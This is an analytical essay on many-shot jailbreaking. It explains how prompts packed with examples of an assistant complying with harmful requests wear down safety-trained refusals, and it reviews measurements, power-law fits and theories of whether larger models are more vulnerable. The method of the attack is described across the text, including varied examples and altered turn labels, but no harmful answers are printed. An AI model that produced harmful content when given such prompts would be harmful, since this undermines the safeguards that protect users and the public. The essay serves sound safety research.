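# In-Context Jailbreaks and Model Capability: Are More Capable Language Models Easier to Attack Through Their Prompts?

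## In-context learning, safety training and jailbreaks

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models in which the attacker fills the prompt with dozens to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds one more request at the end. Given enough examples, a model that would normally refuse the final request tends to continue the pattern and answer it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., NeurIPS 2024) measured the attack on models from several companies and found that larger models tended to need fewer examples.

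This result is awkward because developers build larger models to be more useful, and the ability this attack exploits, learning a task from examples in the prompt, is part of what makes them useful. If the result holds generally, making models more capable also makes them more vulnerable to this attack. Whether it does is harder to establish than it looks, partly because people often group several different claims under "scale".

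### Tokens, context windows and learning from examples

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the response is complete. The model can draw only on what training has left in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and on the text in its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the window to a "working memory". The window holds both the prompt and the response, and its size is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

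Anil and colleagues describe context windows growing over the course of 2023 from around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million, enough for several novels or codebases. Products available to customers lagged behind that upper figure. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* that Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024 with a window of 200,000 tokens, and offered a million on Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, when Google and OpenAI already had million-token models.

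Leading models in late 2026 usually have a context window of a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by an independent testing firm, lists that figure for Anthropic's model and equates it to about 1,500 A4 pages. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the same window for OpenAI's model, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reports it for the preview of Alibaba's new flagship. A few systems have larger windows, such as the 4 million tokens announced in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills up, so even if a thousand examples fit in a prompt, their effect may not grow in proportion to their number.

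Those examples work through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call each example a shot. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, give a harmless case. A prompt lists English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with an untranslated English word. The model supplies the French, even if the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Ackerman and Panickssery trace the first demonstration of in-context learning to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and note that the ability also helps with summarising, arithmetic and tasks the user has just made up.

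The effects of in-context learning end with the conversation. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so the model will not translate stray English words unless someone supplies the list again. Training, by contrast, changes the weights, and this is how a model learns to refuse.

### How refusals arise, and what a jailbreak does

After its initial training on huge quantities of text, a language model will continue almost any passage the way it began, including instructions for something dangerous. Developers then apply safety training, which combines fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model trains on sample conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring process rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

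Both methods rely on labels that mark whose words the model is processing. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the usual three: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person asking, and "assistant" for the model's own replies. During training, text under the user label may well be rude, mistaken or harmful, while text under the assistant label nearly always shows good behaviour. A prompt full of bad assistant turns is therefore unlike most safety training data, in which the assistant's earlier turns were a good guide to how it should respond next.

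Safety training makes a refusal by far the most likely continuation of a harmful request, but the harmful answer keeps some small probability, and the knowledge needed to write it generally remains in the weights. A model can also learn to be helpful without learning to refuse. Anil and colleagues, for example, used a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless.

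A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put this formally. Take a harmful prompt *P* that the model *M* would refuse. The attacker applies some transformation *T* to it and submits *T*(*P*) instead. A judge, which may be a person or a program, then looks at the model's response and returns true or false:

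Judge(*M*(*T*(*P*)), *P*) = true if the response fulfils the intent of the original request.

The judge compares the response with *P* rather than the disguised version, because the transformation may have made the wording unrecognizable. In many-shot jailbreaking, the transformation leaves the request unchanged and adds the examples before it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, therefore calls the attack a special case of in-context learning.

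Refusals by models on sale today no longer come from the model's training alone. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* states that the system includes safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request, while its sibling Claude Mythos 5 has none. For the current generation, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version. An attack could therefore fail against one product and succeed against the other although their weights are identical. A test of a deployed product measures the model and its safeguards together, so it can be hard to tell how much of the resistance came from the model.

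### Two measures of success

The obvious way to score an attack is by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the response the attacker wants. If a researcher makes 200 attempts and the judge marks 30 as successful, the rate is 15%. This number is easy to understand and close to what a defender cares about, but it depends on the judge. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery asked two other language models whether each response was appropriate, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues add that a single success rate may not show that an attack fails to reproduce from one run to the next, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses.

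A worse problem for studying trends is that the measured success rate can stay at zero even as an attack improves. Suppose an attack works once in a million attempts, and a longer prompt raises that to once in ten thousand. The attack is now a hundred times more likely to succeed, but a researcher who makes 100 attempts with each prompt will almost certainly see no successes with either. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 failures in a row rule out only true success rates above roughly 3%.

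Researchers can instead compute the probability that the model assigns to a harmful response directly, without sampling. They usually report it as the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A lower value means the response is more likely, and zero means it is certain.

| Probability of the response | Negative log-likelihood | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
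|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 13.8 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% (one in ten thousand) | 9.2 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 |

The step from one in a million to one in ten thousand, invisible in the success rate, moves the negative log-likelihood from 13.8 to 9.2. The next hundredfold gain, up to 1%, moves it by the same amount again. This is why Anil and colleagues preferred the measure for their work on trends: it registers an attack getting stronger while the attack still almost always fails. For a prompt with *n* examples, each a question *q* with its harmful answer *a*, they computed

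NLL = average of −log P(*a*\* | *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *q*\*),

where *q*\* is the final request, *a*\* is a harmful answer to it that the researchers already have in hand, and the average runs over many choices of request and examples.

The measure's main pitfall is that it gives the probability of only one exact wording of an answer. This hardly matters when the answer is just yes or no. But the probability of a whole paragraph is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and it is minute even for a model that complies readily, because there are so many other ways to say the same thing. Anil and colleagues plot values above 500 for harmful answers to requests about deception, which correspond to probabilities with more than two hundred zeros after the decimal point. Such a value means little by itself, but its change as examples are added is informative. Ackerman and Panickssery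 report an average per token, which gives values of around 1 or 2, so the two papers' figures cannot be compared directly.

The measure also works only on models whose developers expose these probabilities, so Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison.

### Three claims about scale

"Bigger" can refer to at least four properties of a language model. Its size is its number of parameters. Its capability is how well it performs tasks. Its training compute is the amount of calculation used to train it, which grows with both the model's size and the amount of training text. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion. Its context length is the size of its context window.

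These properties often rise together from one generation to the next, but one can easily change without the others. Llama 2 70B, the Meta model in the experiments of Anil and colleagues, has 70 billion parameters and a window of 4,096 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery used Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model with about a ninth of the parameters, and gave it a window twice as long. Capability can change while the weights stay fixed, as when a user lets the same model spend more effort on a task. Capability is also not really a single quantity. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google's model scored a point higher on the firm's overall index at the highest effort setting than at the setting below, but more than five points lower on GDP.pdf, one of the component tests. The size of commercial models is often unknown,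 so Artificial Analysis sorts models with public weights into classes by parameter count and uses price for the rest.

With those distinctions in place, the common worry that more advanced models are more exposed to many-shot jailbreaking turns out to contain three claims:

1. More examples make the attack stronger.
2. Longer context windows admit more examples.
3. Larger models need fewer examples.

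The claim about more examples compares the same model under shorter and longer prompts. It has good support. Anil and colleagues saw the effect in all five models in their main comparison, and Ackerman and Panickssery found it again in Llama 3.1 8B. But the claim would be just as true if models of every size responded to examples at the same rate.

A longer context window allows longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery could reliably fit 49 harmful questions with their answers into 8,192 tokens, or about 170 tokens per pair. At that length, a window of 4,096 tokens holds two dozen pairs and a window of a million holds nearly six thousand. This is why Anthropic remarked in 2024 that the simplest complete defence would be to limit the window, though users would lose the benefit of longer prompts. But a longer window does not necessarily make a model more vulnerable to an attack of a given length.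 If a model from early 2023 could not be jailbroken by any prompt that fit in its window, and its successor can be jailbroken with 300 examples, the window alone could account for the difference.

Of the three claims, the one about larger models is the contested one. It compares different models at the same number of examples, and it is the only claim under which greater capability could itself make a model easier to attack. Anil and colleagues based it on a within-family comparison, which tests models of different sizes built and trained in the same way, and they stated it as a tendency. Anthropic's explanation is that larger models are better at in-context learning, "at least on some tasks".

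A larger model may also absorb its safety training more thoroughly and so start with a lower probability of answering harmfully. Whether its faster learning from the examples in the prompt makes up for that would depend on how many examples there are. Measuring the attack by negative log-likelihood further complicates the comparison, because developers use the same quantity to gauge how well a model predicts text of any kind, and larger models usually predict better. A larger model's lower score on a harmful answer could therefore partly reflect a better grasp of how such answers read, rather than greater susceptibility to the attack. A success rate is less open to that objection, but it stays at zero until the attack begins to work.

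## The first measurements of many-shot jailbreaking

Researchers described shorter versions of the attack about a year before anyone published results with hundreds of examples. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, sorted the jailbreaks circulating online into types and called one of them "few-shot hacking". The attacker writes several misleading examples into the prompt and lets the model continue from them. In the paper's illustration, the model had to label sentences as positive or negative, and the examples had the labels reversed. Rao and colleagues counted any deliberate departure from the assigned task as a jailbreak, even if, as here, the task was harmless and the model produced nothing forbidden.

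A later version of their paper tested 55 jailbreaks of various types on a range of models. The jailbreaks succeeded less often as the models grew, up to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, but success rose again in models tuned further to follow instructions, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Size and training changed together across these models, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, tested prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They put 100 harmful requests to Vicuna 7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. It complied with none of the requests when the prompt had no examples, 10% with one example, 18% with three, and 44% with five.

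In a revised version, Wei and colleagues used longer prompts and added GPT-4, which could fit 20 examples, compared with 10 or 15 for the small open models. With five examples, the attack succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-4 and 45% of the time on Vicuna. GPT-4's rate rose to 46% with ten examples, 79% with fifteen and 81% with twenty. The more capable model was therefore much harder to attack with five examples, which is the opposite of what one would expect if capable models need fewer examples. The comparison proves little about size, because the two models came from different developers and had different safety training. But it shows that the success rate can start rising later in one model than in another and then rise faster. A test at a single prompt length would not reveal this.

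### Three tests and five models

Anil and colleagues extended the method to 256 examples. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and used three kinds of test.

One dataset consisted of requests that break the usage policies of the large AI companies, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated content such as drugs and gambling. The helpful-only model wrote about 10,000 of these requests, and the researchers read 200 from each category to confirm that a direct answer would be harmful. To score the responses, they prompted Claude 2.0 to recognise refusals, which it did with about 98% accuracy on 2,000 human-labelled responses.

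Another test used published yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, mainly psychopathy. The attack succeeded if the model gave the answer that someone with the trait would give. The remaining test ended each prompt with one of 568 innocent questions from users, so only the examples supplied the bad behaviour. The attack succeeded if the reply contained an insult.

When they measured success rates, the researchers kept the final questions the same at every prompt length, so a change in the rate could not come from an easier or harder set of questions. On the policy-breaking requests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses at these rates:

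| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Before rounding, all these rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each is based on 256 attempts. The sampling error would then be about six percentage points either way for rates near 50%. Anil and colleagues summarized their results as no effect at 5 examples and consistent success at 256. For these requests, the first claim is about right, but the second overstates the attack's success on violent and hateful content, where Claude 2.0 still refused most requests at 205 examples.

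They also reported no plateau in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Between 128 and 205 examples, the rate rose by 10 to 22 points in three of the categories. In discrimination it rose by only 3 points, which is within the sampling error, so the rate may have been levelling off there.

Insults took far fewer examples. With about 8, Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time, and with 256 it did so more than 90% of the time. The finding that 5 examples do nothing therefore applies only to certain requests and one model. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with most harmful requests after 15 examples, though those tests used different requests and a different judge.

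Anil and colleagues compared developers by putting the psychopathy questions to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, a small open model. About 128 examples were enough to make each model give the psychopathic answer nearly every time. This is the broadest result in the paper, but it concerns the mildest behaviour. An attacker gains nothing useful when a model agrees with a callous statement, and even a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will often give the psychopathic answer. The comparison also shows little about the effect of size, because the five models differ in so many other ways.

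### Changes of format, changes of topic and a second benchmark

When Anil and colleagues altered the labels on the conversation turns in several ways, the attack grew slightly stronger. They suggest that the altered conversations looked even less like the ones in safety training. The changes affected the initial likelihood of the harmful response but had little effect on how quickly that likelihood rose as examples were added. A prompt containing hundreds of labelled turns is unusual, but variation in the labels may make the attack harder for developers to recognise by its appearance.

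The researchers also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for unfamiliar labels. Over the first few turns, the activations for an unfamiliar label came to resemble those for the standard label it replaced. The model was learning the format from the prompt along with the behaviour.

An attacker who wants dangerous information may have no examples of it to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues therefore tested requests about deception with examples on other subjects. The attack failed when every example came from the discrimination category, but when the examples came from all the categories except deception, it worked as well as it did with matching examples. In most of the other categories, this kind of mismatch weakened the attack, although its success still rose with the number of examples. Variety among the examples seems to matter more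 than a close match to the request, and the researchers suggest that one long, varied prompt might work on almost any request.

Part of the team then repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public benchmark that other researchers had built for comparing attacks. On its 200 standard requests, attacks with 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack on the benchmark. Combining the examples with other known attacks raised the rate to around 40%.

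At the same prompt length, the rates on the team's own requests ran from 29% to 64%, so the HarmBench figure is near the bottom of that range. This may be because GPT-4 was the judge this time, or because the examples came from the benchmark itself, which had few in its smaller categories. Anil and colleagues think the shortage of examples made the attack look weaker than it is. The repeat makes it less likely that a coding error or a lucky choice of requests explains the earlier results. It was still an in-house check on a single model, and it did not test the effect of model size.

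### A power law in the number of examples

Up to 16 examples, most of the success rates in the table are too close to zero to show a trend, so Anil and colleagues turned to the negative log-likelihood. On all three kinds of test, they found that after *n* shots it follows a power law:

NLL = *C* *n*^(−α) + *K*

The constant *C* sets the starting level, since the value after one example is *C* + *K*. The higher this level, the less likely the harmful response is at the start. The exponent α sets how fast the value falls as the attacker adds examples. The value never falls below *K*, however many examples there are.

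If *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log *C* − α log *n*. This is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness. The curves for all five models became straight once the prompts held enough examples. If *K* is positive, the line levels off, and the probability of the harmful response approaches a ceiling of e^(−*K*), which is about 90% for *K* = 0.1 and 37% for *K* = 1. These percentages are meaningful only for short answers such as yes or no.

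The exponent has a large effect on how many shots an attack needs. With *K* = 0, halving the negative log-likelihood takes 2^(1/α) times as many shots, which is 16 times as many at α = 0.25 and 4 times as many at α = 0.5. An attacker who starts from 10 shots and wants to halve the value twice needs 2,560 shots at α = 0.25 and 160 at α = 0.5.

A high intercept and a high exponent work against each other, so two models can change places as the prompt gets longer. Suppose that model A gives the harmful response with a probability of 1% after one example and has an exponent of 0.25. Model B starts at 0.01%, a hundred times lower, but has an exponent of 0.5. If *K* is zero for both and every request is equally hard, the law gives:

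| Shots | Model A: NLL (probability) | Model B: NLL (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 (1%) | 9.2 (0.01%) |
| 4 | 3.3 (4%) | 4.6 (1%) |
| 16 | 2.3 (10%) | 2.3 (10%) |
| 64 | 1.6 (20%) | 1.2 (32%) |
| 256 | 1.2 (32%) | 0.6 (56%) |
| 4,096 | 0.6 (56%) | 0.1 (87%) |

B would look safer than A in a test with four examples, but less safe in a test with 64. GPT-4 may have differed from Vicuna in a similar way to how B differs from A, but success rates alone are not enough to fit the law to either model.

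Anil and colleagues pay close attention to the exponent because a defence that raises only the intercept, as their own fine-tuning did, can be overcome with a longer prompt. Bringing the exponent close to zero would stop extra examples from helping the attacker.

For Claude 2.0, the four categories of policy-breaking requests had similar exponents, meaning that they responded to added examples at much the same rate. Their success rates at 205 examples still ranged from 39% to 73%.

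Researchers can use the law to forecast how long a prompt would have to be for an attack to work, provided that the line stays straight. They checked it up to a few hundred shots, but a million-token window has room for thousands, and the line might not stay straight that far.

The law also fails at the other end. With no examples, *n* is zero and *n*^(−α) is infinite, although the model's actual probability of a harmful response is merely small. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a variant without this problem, which they call a bounded power law:

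NLL = *C*(1 + *n*/*n*c)^(−α) + *K*

*n*c is roughly the number of examples at which the effect sets in. With no examples the value is *C* + *K*, and when *n* is much larger than *n*c the formula behaves like the ordinary power law. If *n*c is 10 and α is 0.5, for instance, the first term falls to half its starting value at 30 examples and a quarter at 150. The bounded law fits short prompts better, but it has an extra adjustable number, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone might explain the better fit.

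*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) derives a different formula by treating in-context learning as a gradual updating of beliefs. On GPT-2 models of several sizes, this formula matched the accuracy of the existing laws. So although the exponent is a useful summary of the measurements, a good fit does not establish that a power law is the true form.

### Harmless tasks follow the same form

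If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful examples, performance on harmless tasks should improve with more examples in the same way. Anil and colleagues tested this on six public sets of questions covering logic, trivia, common sense and popular misconceptions. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also followed power laws as the number of examples grew.

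They take this as some evidence that the two share a mechanism. If they do, a defence that stops a model from learning harmful behaviour from its prompt may also make it worse at learning useful tasks that way, and developers would have to choose between the defence and that ability.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Power laws turn up in many unrelated processes, and Anil and colleagues derived one from a simplified model of attention, the part of a language model that draws information from earlier text. In addition, the curves for harmless tasks came from the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before any safety training, whereas the jailbreak curves came from the finished model. The curves are similar only in their general shape, which does not show that one model learns both kinds of task at the same rate.

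Work on harmless tasks offers a closer parallel. In many-shot jailbreaking, the examples have to overcome the model's trained tendency to refuse. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, 2024) reports that large numbers of examples can override pretraining biases that small numbers cannot. Many-shot jailbreaking shows the same contrast between 5 examples and 256.

Agarwal also found that next-token loss, which underlies the negative log-likelihood, is a limited guide to how well a model performs a task from examples. Likewise, a falling negative log-likelihood does not by itself show that a model complies with a jailbreak. Success rates for Claude 2.0 support the same trend, but the published comparison of model sizes relies on the negative log-likelihood.

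### Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family

To compare model sizes, Anil and colleagues attacked five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labeled from "tiny" to "huge". Each was pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted a separate power law for each size. The larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful response, and their power laws had larger exponents.

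The finding is worrying because larger models have larger exponents. A larger exponent can widen the gap in vulnerability as prompts get longer, and it can overturn an initial advantage, as with model B in the table. More safety training might correct a higher starting probability of harmful answers, but it mainly moves the intercept rather than the exponent. Anil and colleagues conclude that the attack will probably work better on larger models unless someone finds a remedy that leaves their other abilities intact.

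Anil and colleagues worded the result with some caution. They wrote in their April 2024 preprint that the attack "tends to be more effective on larger models", and changed "tends to be" to "is often" in the conference version.

The curves almost certainly come from yes-or-no personality questions, because their values lie mostly between about 0.1 and 1, while those for paragraph-length answers to policy-breaking requests run into the hundreds. The main text cites an appendix section for the same comparison on insults, but that section contains a plot for the psychopathy questions instead. The published evidence for a size effect therefore seems to rest on one of the three kinds of test, the one least like a request for dangerous information.

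The earlier objection that a larger model may simply be better at predicting how a harmful answer reads is weaker when the answer is a single word. A larger model could still be better at working out which answer fits the trait. But the attack depends on the model recognising the pattern in the examples and continuing it, so it is hard to separate skill at the task from susceptibility to the attack on this test.

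### A law in which size leaves the exponent alone

The appendix contains a second analysis of size, and it gives a different picture. Anil and colleagues took models with up to 52 billion parameters from a family older than Claude 2.0, and looked for one formula that would cover all the sizes at once. They call the result a double scaling law. For *n* examples and a model with *N* parameters, it reads:

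NLL = *C*n(1 + *n*/*n*c)^(−αn) + *C*N(1 + *N*/*N*c)^(−αN)

The first term depends only on the number of examples and the second only on the size of the model. The second term replaces the floor *K* in the bounded law, and this floor gets lower as the model gets larger. The exponent for examples, αn, is the same for every model size.

Under this law, adding examples lowers the negative log-likelihood of the response by the same amount in small and large models, so it multiplies the probability of the response by the same factor in both. The larger model starts with a higher probability of giving the response and keeps that advantage, but it does not learn faster from the examples.

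Even so, the large model needs fewer examples to reach a given value. Suppose the first term is 4/√*n* for both models, and the floor is 1.0 for the small model and 0.5 for the large one. To bring the total down to 1.5, the small model's first term must fall to 0.5, which takes 64 examples. The large model's first term only has to fall to 1.0, which takes 16. The small model therefore needs four times as many examples, although the exponents are equal. The large model can also reach 0.9 with 100 examples, which the small model can't do with any number because its total never falls below 1.0.

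So a larger model can need fewer examples without learning faster from them. The two are easy to confuse when fitting curves. Between 16 and 64 examples, the total in this illustration falls from 2.0 to 1.5 in the small model and from 1.5 to 1.0 in the large one. Fitting straight lines to those points on logarithmic axes, without accounting for the floor, would give exponents of about 0.21 and 0.29. The larger model would seem to learn faster, although the true exponent is 0.5 for both.

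Anil and colleagues found that the double law fit two harmless sets of questions well: TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did not seem to fit the psychopathy questions, but the bounded law did when fitted to each model size separately.

The double law's failure on the psychopathy questions gives some support to the main result. The law should have worked if large models differed from small ones only in having a lower floor, so its failure suggests that size does more there than shift the curve by a constant. But the law fit well on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, where a single exponent described every size, and this counts against the general explanation that larger models learn faster from examples of any kind. Anthropic's qualification that larger models are better at in-context learning "at least on some tasks" therefore matters,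 and the tasks on which size raises the exponent may be a minority.

The contrast could also arise because the double law failed for reasons unrelated to the exponent. For instance, safety training may have affected the models unevenly, so that the starting level no longer changed smoothly with size. Anil and colleagues leave the question open and call for further work on where the law holds.

### Limits of the size comparison

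Anthropic does not disclose how many parameters the Claude 2.0 models have, so the five labels only rank them by size. Outsiders cannot tell how much the exponent rises when a model doubles in size, or whether the rise slows among the largest models, so they cannot extrapolate the trend to other models, even roughly. The older family has a published upper limit of 52 billion parameters, but that family was used for the double law.

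The family also comes from a single developer, with its own training data and approach to safety training, so the trend may not hold in other families. Within this family, training compute and capability probably rose along with size, and the experiment cannot show which of these caused the larger exponents. The paper also does not establish that the same reinforcement learning was equally effective at every size.

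The comparison across model sizes also lacks error bars. In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, Anil and colleagues explain that they prioritized showing the same trends on several datasets over reporting precise numbers with error bars on one. That choice is sensible for the effect of adding examples, which appears in every test and every model they tried. It suits the size comparison less well, because that comparison depends on differences between five fitted exponents, and readers cannot tell how large those differences are compared with the uncertainty in each fit. Outsiders could not rerun the analysis to find out, because the models, data and code are proprietary.

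Finally, the models are several generations old. Before publishing, Anil and colleagues briefed other developers about the attack, and Anthropic had already added some mitigations to its own systems. A later model may resist 256 examples because its developer trained it to resist this attack or filters its prompts, so its resistance alone would not refute the trend measured among models from 2023.

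## Theories of why examples override refusals

The evidence that larger models have larger exponents comes from one family of models and a few fitted curves. A theory that predicted the trend would give some reason to expect it in other families. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how examples override a refusal, but hardly any include model size as a variable. Under most of them, a larger model would be easier to attack only if it also differed in some other way, such as how much it infers from each example.

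### An attention head that averages the examples

Anil and colleagues derived a power law from a simplified model of attention with one important attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Early layers gather the content of each shot onto the shot's last token. The head then attends equally to these last tokens and writes the average of their contents onto a token in the final question. The remaining layers produce the response from the question and this average, with no other access to the shots.

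If *v*ᵢ is what the head would copy from shot *i* alone, its output after *n* shots is

*h*ₙ = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*.

When the attacker draws the shots at random from a large pool, this average approaches the mean of the pool, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The attack's success might seem likely to approach its limit at the same rate. But the errors point in different directions and cancel out on average, so only their squares affect the expected success, and the squares shrink in proportion to 1/*n*:

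expected success after *n* shots ≈ limit + constant/*n*.

Success therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent −1, so each doubling of the shots halves the remaining gap. If the limit is above zero, the negative log-likelihood follows the same law, with α = 1.

Anil and colleagues describe a second way to get this exponent. Every prompt begins with a special start token, which draws some attention away from the examples. If it draws *s* times as much attention as one example, its share of the attention is *s*/(*n* + *s*), which also falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

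Arora and colleagues object that neither version can be the real mechanism, because the power law becomes infinite at zero shots and laws that level off at both ends fit real models better. The objection is weak against the averaging argument, which is an approximation for large numbers of shots. It fails against the start-token argument, because *s*/(*n* + *s*) equals (1 + *n*/*s*)^(−1). This is the bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and *n*c = *s*, which stays finite at zero shots.

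The success rates for Claude 2.0 are a bigger problem. If each doubling of the number of shots halves the gap between the success rate and its limit, the rates for requests about deception at 64 and 128 shots imply a limit of about 66% and a rate of about 57% at 205 shots. The measured rate at 205 shots was 72.7%, and sampling error would not readily explain the difference.

A language model's size could affect the limit and the constant in this theory, but the exponent comes from the averaging and would be 1 for every language model. So the theory suggests why the curve might be a power law, but it cannot explain larger exponents in larger models. Anil and colleagues left the question of whether real models use either mechanism to future work.

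### Weighing two hypotheses

The Bayesian account treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about the source of the text. A model pretrained on many kinds of writing predicts the next word better if it can identify which kind it is processing. The simplest version has two hypotheses, that the assistant in this conversation refuses harmful requests or that it complies with them. Safety training makes the second hypothesis very improbable at first, and each example of compliance makes it more probable.

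Suppose that each example is *r* times as likely to come from a complying assistant as from a refusing one, and that the examples are otherwise independent. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds of complying after *n* shots = prior odds × *r*ⁿ.

With prior odds of one in a million and *r* = 2, it takes about 20 shots to reach even odds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. With *r* = 4, it takes about 10. Cutting the prior odds a thousandfold, to one in a billion, adds only about 10 shots in the first case and 5 in the second. The probability of the complying assistant grows as follows:

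| Shots | Prior one in a million, *r* = 2 | Prior one in a million, *r* = 4 | Prior one in a billion, *r* = 2 | Prior one in a billion, *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 51% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% | 99.9% | 0.003% | 52% |
| 20 | 51% | over 99.99% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 52% | over 99.99% |

If each example multiplies the odds of compliance by *r*, the number of examples needed for even odds is log(1/prior odds) / log *r*. Safety training that only lowers the prior is therefore a poor defence against long prompts, since even a thousandfold reduction in the prior odds means the attacker needs only a few more examples. Halving log *r* would double the length of the attack, and at *r* = 1 the examples would have no effect.

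The formula shows how larger models could be more vulnerable, though it doesn't require them to be. A model that predicts text better may also distinguish more sharply between a complying assistant and a refusing one, which would raise its *r*. Better safety training might not make up for this. In the table, the model with a prior of one in a billion and *r* = 4 is as easy to attack at 10 shots as the model with a prior of one in a million and *r* = 2, and it is easier to attack with more shots.

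As a description of real attacks, the two-hypothesis version is too simple. It has the attack finished within a few dozen shots, when Claude 2.0 still refused many requests after 205. It also gives prompt length no role of its own, although harmless padding can weaken refusals too. Arora and colleagues deal with the number of shots by adding an efficiency coefficient, written here as *k*, so that each shot counts as only a fraction of a full update. Their law for the probability of the next example is

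*p* = [ρ₊P₊^(*kn*+1) + ρ₋P₋^(*kn*+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(*kn*) + ρ₋P₋^(*kn*)],

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities they give to an example. This is the odds formula with *r* = (P₊/P₋)^*k*. If *k* is 0.05, a shot that would have doubled the odds raises them by only 3.5%, and an attack that would have needed 20 shots needs 400.

### Tests of the Bayesian law

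Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models that they could train from scratch. The models had the same design as GPT-2, with between 8 and 114 million parameters, and were trained on artificial sequences generated by five random processes. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on sequences from one of the processes, as a stand-in for safety training, and measured how well examples from the other four restored the suppressed behaviour.

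As fine-tuning went on, the prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured process, and larger models needed more fine-tuning data before this happened. But the models' knowledge of each process changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size. The later shift of the prior in larger models is a different size effect from the one in the Claude 2.0 family. The same amount of safety training therefore lowers the prior less in a larger model, so an attacker would need somewhat fewer shots, though each shot would be no more powerful. A developer could correct this with more training.

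The size effect also depended on how the researchers trained the models. In their main experiments, they gave every model about the same amount of computation. When they instead gave every model the same number of training steps, the small models were undertrained, which made the effect of size look larger than it was. Any comparison between small and large models could have this problem.

The fitted efficiency also rose with the length of each example, particularly in the larger models, which fits the idea that larger models learn faster from examples. Harmful answers in a real attack are often long, so larger models might learn more from them. But the largest model tested was about 70 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and its sequences had no meaning.

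Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one continuation over another and is closer to the way developers teach refusals. This method disrupted more of what the models had learned, including their predictions for the favoured process, and every law fitted the curves less well as training continued. So the finding that training mainly moves the prior may not apply to all methods of safety training.

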